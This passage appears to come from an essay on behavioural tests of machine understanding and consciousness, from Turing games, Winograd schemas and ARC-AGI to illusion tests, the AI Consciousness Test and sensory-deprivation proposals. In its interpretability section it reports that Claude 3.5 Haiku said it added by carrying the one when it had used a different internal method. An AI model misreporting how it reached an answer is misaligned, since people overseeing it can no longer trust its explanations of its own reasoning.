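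| Machine | Length of game | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
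| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |
| ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish | 30 to 100 minutes | 44%, with 8% undecided |
| GPT-4-Turbo | No limit | 1 game in 37 |

GPT-4-Turbo's poor result probably has more to do with the model and its instructions than with the length of the games. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that earlier models passed because the games were short, but GPT-5 still did better than chance after fifteen minutes, and the Finnish games lasted at least half an hour.

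The Finnish result is weaker than it looks because it rests on only 36 games. The model passed if the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. With so few games, a model that judges could spot two times out of three on average would still have passed nearly half the time.

None of these machines could have been a table of conversations. A judge who types 40 words a minute and divides her time equally between two partners can send each of them about 100 words in five minutes. At five bits a word, the figure Shieber used for ordinary English, she could send any of about 10<sup>150</sup> different messages. That is slightly fewer than the number of bits Shieber allowed for a store the size of the universe, but nobody could build a table with anywhere near that many entries. In fifteen minutes the number rises to about 10<sup>450</sup>, which is more than even a store that size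 could hold.

A program can also fool judges with tricks. ELIZA, the keyword program from 1966, fooled judges slightly more often than GPT-4o did in the five-minute games, although GPT-4o could answer far more questions. Judges mostly made small talk, and they tended to pick as human whoever made typing errors or didn't know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". The Finnish judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a person, and they were wrong more often than right when they did. They did better when they probed known weaknesses of language models.

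In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Turing had something like probing in mind when he compared his game to an oral examination, which can show whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a poet why she wrote "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and she answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. He suggests "a winter's day", and she says that nobody wants to be compared to one. An examiner like this would learn much more about a machine's grasp of poetry than a judge who made small talk, but a machine that answered too well might no longer pass for an ordinary person.

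Behavioural tests can also cover tasks other than conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) had 1,916 human judges compare people and machines on six tasks, including describing pictures, estimating colours and predicting where a viewer will look.

### Adding a body

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought a test of conversation alone left out too much. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991) he proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must do everything a person can do with objects and people as well as with words. If someone asks it for the red cup, it has to find the cup and pass it to them. Harnad set no time limit, and in principle the test could last a lifetime.

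Such a robot would need what *The Singleton Fallacy* (Sahlgren and Carlsson, 2021) calls referential understanding, the ability to connect words with things in the world. The paper distinguishes this from a structural grasp of how words go together, and from the social ability to recognise what a speaker intends. A judge who sees only text can learn a lot about a machine's grasp of structure and something about its grasp of intentions, but she can't tell whether it would recognise an object such as a cup.

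Harnad also thought his test would defeat Searle's argument. The man in the room can take over any computation, since he only has to follow the same program. A robot also has sensors, and turning light into electrical signals isn't a computation. If the man receives only the signals, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so his ignorance proves nothing about the whole robot. If he does the sensors' job too, by looking at the cup himself, he sees what the word refers to.

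This argument relies heavily on the sensors. A person who loses her sight still understands "red cup", and few people think that her understanding was in her retina. Searle could say that the man has taken over every part that might plausibly have understood, and still understands nothing. Harnad held that passing the test would give us the same evidence that a robot has a mind as we have about one another, but he never claimed that it would be proof.

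The Loebner Prize, an annual competition for chatbots that ran from 1991 to 2019, reserved a gold medal for a version of the Total Turing Test and never awarded it. Temtsin and colleagues know of no current technology that could pass the test. Machines are further from passing it than any other test in the table.

### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, who devised the Summation Room, disliked the Turing test because it rewarded evasion and jokes. He, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a replacement in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). A typical item reads, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The machine has to say what is too big. If the tester changes "big" to "small", the answer switches from the trophy to the suitcase. The idea came from a pair of sentences that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1972.

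Changing one word is a good way to detect a machine that answers by habit. A machine that always picks the trophy gets exactly one sentence of the pair right, so it scores 50% if the tester marks the sentences separately and zero if she requires both answers to be right. Levesque and his colleagues also wanted questions that a machine couldn't answer by counting which words often occur together on the internet.

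In a 2016 contest the best program got 58% right, not much better than chance. Three years later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems, and the model scored 90% on the standard set of 273. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan and several of the challenge's founders accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that the machines had acquired common sense.

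One reason for doubt was that some schemas were easier than their authors had thought, and in others ordinary word associations revealed the answer. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that models of the time did considerably worse when they had to get both sentences of a pair right. But those models are now very old, so their mistakes are not good evidence of limits on current ones.

The format was also vulnerable to memorisation, a weakness unrelated to language. Each question has two possible answers, so the answers to the whole standard set fit in 273 bits, or 35 bytes. Once the questions were on the internet, a high score alone couldn't rule out a look-up table. A tester can write new schemas, but writing good ones is slow.

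### Puzzles of any size

Computers can generate some kinds of puzzle at any size the tester likes. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used four such puzzles to test "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767.

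The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved small puzzles and failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size they began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. Many readers took these results as proof that the models only repeated patterns from their training.

Alex Lawsen replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that some of the failures came from the test. One puzzle, which involved ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple researchers had marked the models wrong for not solving it. For the largest towers, the list of moves was longer than the models could print. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen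 disks, the models wrote it correctly.

His point about length doesn't explain every failure, because a ten-disk solution would have fitted within the limit. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests and found that models could solve solvable river-crossing puzzles with more than a hundred pairs, but still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about eight disks.

Small errors explain part of the remaining failures. Suppose a model knows the rule and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time. It will complete all 1,023 moves for ten disks about 36% of the time, but all 32,767 moves for fifteen disks only about once in 170 trillion attempts. A person adding very long numbers by hand has the same problem. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues avoided it by asking a small model for one move at a time, giving it the rule and the current position, and taking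 a vote among repeated answers. Their system solved a twenty-disk tower in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

So failure on a large puzzle is poor evidence that a machine works from a table, and success can be poor evidence that it doesn't. The standard Tower of Hanoi can have any number of disks, but there is only one starting position for each number. The solutions for one to twenty disks total about two million moves and would fit in less than a megabyte. A tester who wants to exclude a table should start from a random arrangement of the disks. There are 3<sup>*n*</sup> arrangements of *n* disks, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> for a hundred disks.

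### Rules that the machine has to discover

In the puzzles above, the machine is given the rules. The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI so that the machine has to work them out. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. The next puzzle has a different rule, so a procedure that solves one puzzle may be useless for the next. Grids have at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. The number of possible puzzles is therefore finite, but there are 10<sup>900</sup> possible grids of the largest size alone.

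The third version consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, and scores higher for using fewer actions.

The best models now score close to 100% on all three versions. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were less than three percentage points behind on each. As recently as July, GPT-5.6 had scored under 8% on the third.

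Part of that jump came from the test set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the settings, which let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. The organisers confirmed the effect with the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes, and up to 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning between turns. Like giving someone back his scratch paper, this gives the model no new information about the games. Chollet made the same distinction, and The Decoder quotes him as ruling out set-ups that "contain knowledge about the benchmark format" but allowing general settings that are open to every user.

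Counting actions helps rule out the small programs that search blindly, like the one that plays a chess endgame by trying everything. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games first. Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. It recorded the positions of objects and the effects of controls in its notes, using a shorthand it had made up.

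Smaller systems can also do well without an internet connection. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that in this year's contest for offline programs, the best entry on the second version scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. For the games, Frieder's agents try a few actions at a time to test a hypothesis, then record which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

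Passing therefore rules out much more than stored answers as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out long practice with puzzles of the same general kind, which developers can generate in huge numbers. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and does not treat a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the result impressive. He says the key unknown is how robust the ability is, and adds that outsiders know little about how the system works.

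### Explaining a concept and using it

Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Is a Process*, recommend testing a system as teachers often test students, by asking it to explain an idea and then apply it to a new case. They recommend this because a system that has passed one test can fail when the tester changes the context slightly. They doubt that any single test could be enough to show understanding.

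Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when they asked it to fill in the missing word of a poem with that scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the word rhymed, it said no. The name comes from the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

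The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then measured how often the models failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly, on a scale where 1 means no better than chance. The rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for producing and editing them. On a yes-or-no question, 0.55 means a wrong answer a little over a quarter of the time.

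All seven models came out in 2024 or early 2025, so these rates describe systems that developers have since replaced several times. The study's explanation of why exams work for people is more lasting. A few questions are enough to test a student because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku and pick one out will rarely think that haiku have nine lines. If a machine can make mistakes that no person would, questions that are adequate for students may not reveal them.

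This gives a tester a better reason to ask a machine many questions than the fact that infinitely many exist. It also gives her a reason to vary them, since she would have learned less about GPT-4o from a thousand requests for definitions than from asking it to finish one poem.

People have gaps of this kind too. Many of us can explain what a sonnet is but would write one badly. However, we don't usually explain rhyme and then immediately fail to notice that two words don't rhyme.

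### What language models store

After these studies, one could still suspect that a language model is an enormous table of things people have written. Models do store some text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), gave one model the beginnings of passages from its training data and estimated that it could continue at least 1% of that data word for word. John Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 450 gigabytes, enough for several hundred thousand novels.

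A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each holds 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, which is enough to store a lot of text but only a tiny number of prompts. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 100,000 of them. That allows 10<sup>15</sup> possible three-token prompts, so even a table with a single bit for each would not fit in the model. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even if we count only ordinary English, at five bits a word, the table would be full before the prompts were nine words long, and people send these models whole books.

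A more careful version of the suspicion is that a model finds the nearest stored passage and adjusts it. No number of prompts can rule this out, because the adjusting would be a general procedure. The question then is how much of the model's output comes from the adjustment rather than the stored passage, and the best way to find out is to examine the model's internal workings.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network to add on a clock face with 113 hours. There are 12,769 possible sums, and they showed it about a third of them. At first the network memorised those sums and failed on the rest. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too. By then it was turning each number into an angle and combining the rotations, a method that works for every pair.

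A large model can mix the two. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the answer. Another worked out the last digit, using what amounts to a small stored table of single-digit sums. Levesque's pamphlet for adding also begins with such a table, so using one isn't suspicious in itself. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the correct answer, 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do. That is a correct way to add, but the model hadn't used it, so a tester who relied on the explanation would have been wrong about the procedure.

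### Problems that nobody had solved

A tester who asks ordinary questions needs a sample of them, chosen under the right conditions, because any one answer might be stored. But one correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved before is enough to show that the machine didn't look it up, because no training text contains the answer and no programmer could have put it in a table without solving the problem first.

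The problem has to be unsolved, not just obscure. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, explained that GPT-5 had located published solutions he hadn't known about. A tester should also ask for a proof instead of a verdict, since a machine can guess whether a conjecture is true and be right half the time.

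A year later OpenAI had much better evidence. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check.

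The single prompts matter because a mathematician who steers a model through a long conversation may supply the key ideas herself, which would make the model partly like Block's two-way radio. The total matters because it lets us calculate the rate of solutions or progress, roughly 9% (372 of about 4,000 problems), whereas one celebrated proof would leave us guessing how many attempts had failed. Most professional mathematicians would solve none of the 4,000, so a low rate is no sign that the model lacks understanding, and only its successes are useful as evidence.

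These results are strong evidence of competence. Block credited his table's clever replies to its programmers, but we cannot do the same here, because nobody had thought of these proofs beforehand. The model did learn its methods from human mathematicians, but they also learn their methods from each other.

The results are weaker evidence of how the model is organised, because a machine can also find something new by brute force. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin had a computer search for a counterexample to a conjecture Leonhard Euler made in 1769. It found that 27<sup>5</sup> + 84<sup>5</sup> + 110<sup>5</sup> + 133<sup>5</sup> = 144<sup>5</sup>. No table contained that equation, and nobody thinks the computer understood number theory. Blind search can't explain most long proofs, since there are far too many strings of symbols to try. A model that finds hundreds of such proofs must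 have some efficient way of choosing promising steps, but the finished proofs don't show whether it chooses them as a mathematician would.

Searle would also be unmoved because a computer can check a proof without any idea of what a number is. It only confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by rules about the form of the symbols. Mathematics gives us the most reliable way of telling that a new answer is correct, but that method is purely syntactic. If the rule book in Searle's room were good enough, the man could produce a proof that mathematicians had sought for a century without knowing what it was about.

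## Behavioural tests of conscious experience

Searle came to argue that running a program is not enough for consciousness, just as it is not enough for understanding. If the two go together, as he believed, a tester might answer him by looking for conscious experience directly instead of asking harder questions about stories or sums. Researchers have proposed several behavioural tests for conscious experience. Like arithmetic tests, some of these need new questions, because a machine could have stored the answers to old ones.

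### Unfamiliar illusions

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2017), in *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents*, proposed testing machines with visual illusions, pictures that look different from how they are. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Nobody could discover this appearance just by measuring the lines. Yampolskiy argues that if a machine reports what people see in an illusion that is new to it, it must have experienced the illusion too, though perhaps in a different way.

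The tester shows the machine an illusion and asks a multiple-choice question, such as how many black dots it sees or how many of the lines are curved. The machine must not have seen the illusion before or be able to look it up, so ideally the tester makes a new one each time. She repeats the test until guessing is an unlikely explanation for its correct answers. If each question has four options, a machine that guesses will get ten in a row right about once in a million attempts. A machine that fails might still have experiences, because its experiences could be unlike ours.

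One objection is that a machine might predict what people would say without having any experience itself. Yampolskiy replies that if the machine simulates a human looking at the picture "and that generates experiences", then the whole machine has those experiences. But the objection was that the simulation might generate only predictions, so Yampolskiy is assuming that there is experience, which the test was supposed to determine.

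Some of these predictions are also easy to make. A grey square looks lighter against a dark background than against a light one. Suppose a program subtracts a fifth of the background's brightness from the square's measured brightness. A square that measures 50 comes out as 46 on a background of 20 and as 34 on a background of 80, so the program reports that the first looks lighter, as a person would. It can do this for any number of new squares. The rule is a general procedure, like carrying in addition, and few people would think that a program with one line of arithmetic sees grey.

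A new kind of illusion is a harder test than a new example of a familiar kind, because even vision scientists often can't predict what people will see in it. A program that predicted several of these correctly would probably have to copy a good deal of human visual processing. But some of that processing happens in the retina, before anyone is aware of seeing anything, so the program might still leave out whatever produces the experience.

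Yampolskiy concludes that today's AI systems are already conscious in a rudimentary way, because fairly simple neural networks are susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion. A review he quotes describes even simpler models that show similar biases without any learning, some of them by imitating how cells filter an image. People who doubt that a filter has experiences will probably see this as a reason to reject the test.

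### What vision-language models do with illusions

Models that accept both pictures and text have been trained on a great deal of text about famous illusions. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested eight such models on pictures that only resemble illusions. He removed the trick from ten well-known illusions, so that the Müller-Lyer lines had obviously different lengths and the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit became an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the real illusions, but they also called most of the fakes illusions. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they called nearly all the fakes illusions. The other five models did poorly on everything.

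Ullman prefers not to argue about subjective experience. He thinks the models probably matched each picture to similar ones from their training rather than reproducing the errors of human vision. His scoring also shows a problem for Yampolskiy's test. He gave a model credit either for being fooled by a real illusion or for explaining that it was one. A person who knows the Müller-Lyer illusion can truthfully say that the lines look unequal though they are equal, but a machine can learn to say this from a textbook.

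Sun, Li and colleagues (*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, 2026) ran a larger experiment with 27 illusions and 15 models. One of the illusions was the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look different in size because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. The researchers altered the pictures to change the correct answer, for example by making the two circles actually differ in size. They also made control pictures without the misleading surroundings. They asked each question in two opposite forms ("same?" and "different?") and gave credit only if both answers were right, so a model that guessed each time would score 25%.

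| Model | Classic illusions | Changed illusions | Controls for classic | Controls for changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21% | 92% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% |

GPT-5 did much worse than guessing on the changed illusions because it kept giving the answer that was right for the famous version. The controls show that it had some trouble seeing the differences even without the familiar surroundings, but that those surroundings made this far worse. Many models still gave the original answer when the change was large enough for people to notice reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, seems to have relied more on the picture itself.

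When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 to ignore what it already knew and compare carefully, its score on altered versions of size illusions rose by 64 percentage points, but its score on the originals fell by 84. GPT-5 may have begun to see the originals as people do, or it may have replaced one habitual answer with another. The scores don't show which. Sun and colleagues mark an answer as right if it gives the true sizes, whereas in Yampolskiy's test the right answer to a classic illusion is the false one that people are tempted to give.

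A few months later, in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to score 90% on 630 pictures in a competition. They first edited the pictures to weaken the illusions. To compare two circles, their program laid a mirror image of one over the other, so that any difference in size left a visible ring. They also warned the model about each illusion and took a majority vote among five answers. Like measuring with a ruler, this is a sensible way to find out whether two circles are equal, but it has little to do with how they look.

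Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are poor evidence about current ones. The scores do support Yampolskiy's rule about new items, because a model could answer questions about a famous illusion without using the picture much. But a model that measures the circles accurately instead of reciting a remembered answer gives us no better reason to think it has experiences.

### The AI Consciousness Test

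In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the physicist Edwin Turner proposed a test that uses conversation instead of pictures. Most adults easily grasp ideas that seem to depend on having an inner life, such as a soul that survives death. The tester finds out how quickly and readily a machine grasps them too. The easiest questions are about whether it thinks of itself as anything more than its physical self. Harder ones are about philosophical problems, including why there is any experience at all. At the hardest level, the tester sees whether the machine comes up with such an idea by itself.

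A machine could learn to say such things from people, so Schneider and Turner require the tester to isolate it during the test. It must not have internet access or any knowledge from which it could learn about consciousness or the brain. If it still wonders whether it could exist without its body, they think the idea probably came from its own experience. They treat passing as sufficient but not necessary evidence of consciousness, since a conscious animal or infant would fail.

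Bishop (2018), in *Is Anyone Home?*, objects that a look-up table could pass the test. He cites Block's machine, which would be far too big to build, but he also describes a much smaller one. Schneider had said at a conference in 2017 that if one machine passed, any other that gave exactly the same answers to the same questions would pass too. Bishop points out that somebody could write a trivial program that contains only those questions and the accepted answers, and that by that reasoning it would have to count as conscious.

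Fresh, secret questions easily expose this program, because it has no answer to anything outside its list. But Bishop can still ask why the program's answers to the old questions should count for less than the first machine's, if the answers alone are sufficient. A good reply is that examiners ignore even correct answers from a candidate who saw the paper beforehand, because those answers are no longer evidence of what she knows.

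The isolation rule could defend the test in the same way. Whoever wrote the answers for Bishop's program knew about consciousness, so the program contains the sort of human knowledge that Schneider and Turner want to keep out, and it breaks their rule before the tester asks anything. Bishop calls the test purely behavioural, but with this defence it no longer is, because the tester can discover the violation only by investigating where the program came from.

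If an isolated machine gives thoughtful answers to questions nobody has asked before, the tester has ruled out both a list of answers and imitation. The machine must have worked out its answers by some general procedure, but that procedure may not involve experience. Asked whether it is anything more than its physical self, a program might reason that it is not the same thing as its hardware, because its engineers could copy it to another computer and destroy the first one. This is a good argument, and a program could reach it from facts about file copying. Questions about what pain or colour is like would be harder to answer in this way, but it is also harder to see how an isolated machine would learn the words for them.

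### Isolating a language model

Language models learn from enormous collections of human writing, so cutting off their internet access before the test comes too late to keep that writing from them. One of Bishop's reviewers similarly argued that isolating a machine in a box achieves nothing if the whole web is stored inside with it. David Chalmers asks in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) whether anyone could build a language model that describes consciousness without having trained on anything about consciousness or closely related subjects.

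Developers would have to remove the relevant passages before training, and these are hard to identify. Philosophy books and brain science are obvious places to start, but novels, letters and recipes are also full of remarks about how things taste, hurt or look. Prentner (2025), in *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation*, doubts that a model could acquire a rich enough vocabulary without such remarks. He adds that even carefully filtered text might contain the concept of consciousness implicitly, in patterns of word co-occurrence, which language models are very good at picking up. Outsiders also rarely know what text a developer has used for training.

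The amount of text makes this worse. Suppose one word in a hundred in a collection of ten trillion words belongs to a passage about somebody's experience, and a filter catches 99.9% of those passages. About a hundred million words will still get through, as many as in a thousand novels. A stricter filter would remove more of them, but also more of the ordinary language the model needs to understand the questions.

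Training can also make a model deny being conscious. Chalmers notes that soon after some people got language models to say they were conscious, others easily got them to say they weren't. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) examines trained denial in 115 models. If developers have taught a model what to say about its own consciousness, its answer is weak evidence either way.

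Prentner suggests tracing how a model produces its remarks about itself. A remark that depended on the model's monitoring of its own states would be more interesting than one copied from a novel. This seems to me the best available substitute for isolation, though it requires the tester to examine the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues tried to avoid relying on models' self-reports. They told nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and score that many points, but said that choosing 3 would also cause a momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and switched once it passed a certain level. Biologists look for similar trade-offs in animals, for instance between tasty food and uncomfortable cold.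 But the animal actually gets cold, whereas the models only read the word "pain", and a table with ten entries, one for each pain rating, could reproduce their choices. Keeling and colleagues don't claim the game can settle whether a model feels anything.

### Sunsets, odd pictures and mazes

Schweizer (2012), in *Could There be a Turing Test for Qualia?*, proposes a test in which the tester questions a robot in an environment they share. The proposal builds on Harnad's Total Turing Test and Block's distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its information is available for reasoning, speech and action, and phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Schweizer thinks a robot that can pick the piece of fruit from a platter and throw it out of the window must have access consciousness, but that a sleepwalker might do the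 same without phenomenal consciousness.

Schweizer's test includes long, detailed questioning about what things are like for the robot. The robot and the tester look at the same paintings, hear the same concertos and drink the same wine, and she compares its reactions with her own. In his sample conversation, the robot is admiring a sunset over the Pacific when the tester secretly stirs Marmite into its Chardonnay. Nobody could prepare a reply to every such surprise, so the test is very good at exposing stored answers. But a robot with chemical sensors could detect the Marmite and complain about it, and Schweizer accepts that access consciousness alone might be enough to pass. A pass would give us the same behavioural evidence that we have about other people. But we also know that other people have brains like ours, and he suspects that experience depends on the physical properties of those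 brains.

The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi suggested showing a machine a picture, such as an office desk with a potted plant where the keyboard should be, and asking what is wrong with it. To notice the mistake, the machine has to know how ordinary things go together, and no programmer could list every way of getting a scene wrong. A model trained on millions of normal pictures might still notice it because the combination is improbable. Bishop mentions that Koch and Tononi's theory of consciousness makes them doubt that any ordinary digital computer could be conscious, so if one passed, they would have to give up either the theory or the test.

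In the Maze Test, a language model reads a description of a small maze seen from above and has to give directions from the point of view of someone walking through it. *Assessing Consciousness-Related Behaviors in Large Language Models Using the Maze Test* (Pimenta, Schlippe and Schaaff, 2025) links this task to keeping track of oneself, planning and a sense of sequence. Each of 12 models attempted 34 mazes. Given five solved examples, Gemini 2.0 Pro got 53% of the mazes completely right, and no other model got more than 18%. DeepSeek-R1 completed an average of 81% of the steps before its first mistake but solved only 18% of the mazes.

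Pimenta and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the models couldn't maintain a stable self-model. The gap suggests that the mistakes came late, since a model equally likely to go wrong at every step would have got much less far on average. But the models might have failed at one particular kind of step, such as the last turn towards the exit. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores matter less now than the design of the test.

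Using new mazes doesn't even rule out a look-up table here. Every maze has ten squares in two rows of five, with 13 places for an inner wall and 14 places on the outside for a door, so there are at most about 1.5 million mazes. A phone could store the solutions to all of them. A short program that tries each path and keeps track of left and right would be smaller still. Pimenta and colleagues say that the test measures abilities related to consciousness, not consciousness itself.

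### Watching a machine with no input

In experiments at McGill University, people deprived of sensation hallucinated, became distressed and gave up within 48 hours. Wolfson (2026), in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*, proposes cutting off a machine's input to see whether it asks for stimulation or shows signs of distress. He thinks such behaviour would be the strongest external evidence of consciousness, as long as nobody had trained the machine for this situation. He also argues that no look-up table could produce it, because without any input "a lookup table has nothing to look up".

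Some look-up tables can respond to silence. A table can have an entry for an empty input, just as a telephone system can have a recording for callers who don't speak. If the machine has a clock, the table can also have entries for how long the silence has lasted. The machine might print "Hello?" after five minutes, ask whether something is wrong after an hour, and ask for company after a day. One entry for each minute would cover 48 hours with 2,880 entries, fewer than a printed table of two-digit sums has. McDermott's version of Block's machine already needs something similar, because it has to type its replies at believable times.

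Silence is one of the easiest inputs to store answers for, because the look-up table never has to branch when the tester says nothing.

If Wolfson allows the machine under test to have a clock, he must allow the look-up table one too. He could object that a clock reading is an input, but the circuits of any running computer change with time, so by that definition no working machine is ever without input and nobody could carry out his test.

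His condition about training is a better defence. He could disqualify the table because somebody would have had to write its pleas for company in advance. The tester would then be relying on the machine's history, as with Schneider and Turner's test. Language models are again awkward cases, because they were trained on many accounts of prisoners and castaways. They also normally do no computation between messages. If a program runs one on an empty prompt, it will still produce text, because it generates likely words one after another whether or not anyone has written to it.

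Wolfson wants ethics committees to protect machines that show signs of distress, in case they can suffer, but he doesn't claim that his test could prove a machine conscious. The precaution may be reasonable, and it doesn't depend on whether a look-up table could show the same signs.

### What new items can add

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 90% chance that a machine has stored its answers, a 9% chance that it follows a general procedure without experiencing anything, and a 1% chance that it follows a general procedure and has experiences. She asks it many new questions, and it answers them all well. Stored answers are now almost ruled out, so nearly all the probability is split between the other two possibilities, still at nine to one. The chance that the machine has experiences has risen from 1% to about 10%.

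It will stay at 10% however many more questions of this kind she asks, because both sorts of general procedure would answer them equally well. To change it, she needs questions that a machine with experiences would answer better than one without. Yampolskiy hoped to find such questions in unfamiliar illusions, and Schneider and Turner in conversations with an isolated machine.

Her starting figures also matter a great deal. Someone who is certain that no computer could have experiences will still be at 0% after the test, while someone who already thinks that any machine with good general abilities is conscious needs only to rule out stored answers. Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* argues that Schneider's tests face this difficulty because people who distrust outward behaviour enough to want a special test will also worry that a well-designed machine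 could fake a pass.

Researchers can check whether an arithmetic question separates good machines from bad ones by trying it on machines whose abilities they know. Nobody can do this for conscious experience, because there is no machine that everyone agrees is conscious, or would be conscious if it passed. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) examines a test used in brain research to decide whether a system's responses fall into two distinct states or vary by degrees. Applied unchanged to simulated language-model data that varied by degrees, the test wrongly indicated two states in 651 of 1,000 runs under the least favourable setting. The researchers could detect this error only because they had generated the data and knew the right answer, but they can't generate data in which they know that something is conscious.
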